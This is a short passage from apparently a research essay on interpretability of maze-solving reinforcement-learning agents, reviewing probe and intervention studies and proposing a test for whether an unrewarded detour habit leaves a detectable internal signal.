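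No one seems to have run the whole test on an unrewarded habit. Arghal and colleagues came closest, combining the key mazes, the probes and some interventions in one study, but their map probes had no category for keys. Mini and colleagues redirected their agent towards cheese, and Bush and colleagues redirected theirs along routes for boxes, but training had rewarded both agents for reaching those ends. A small maze agent with a harmless detour would be the easiest place to start, because researchers could retrain it from many seeds and check whether the same signal appears only in the agents that make the detour.
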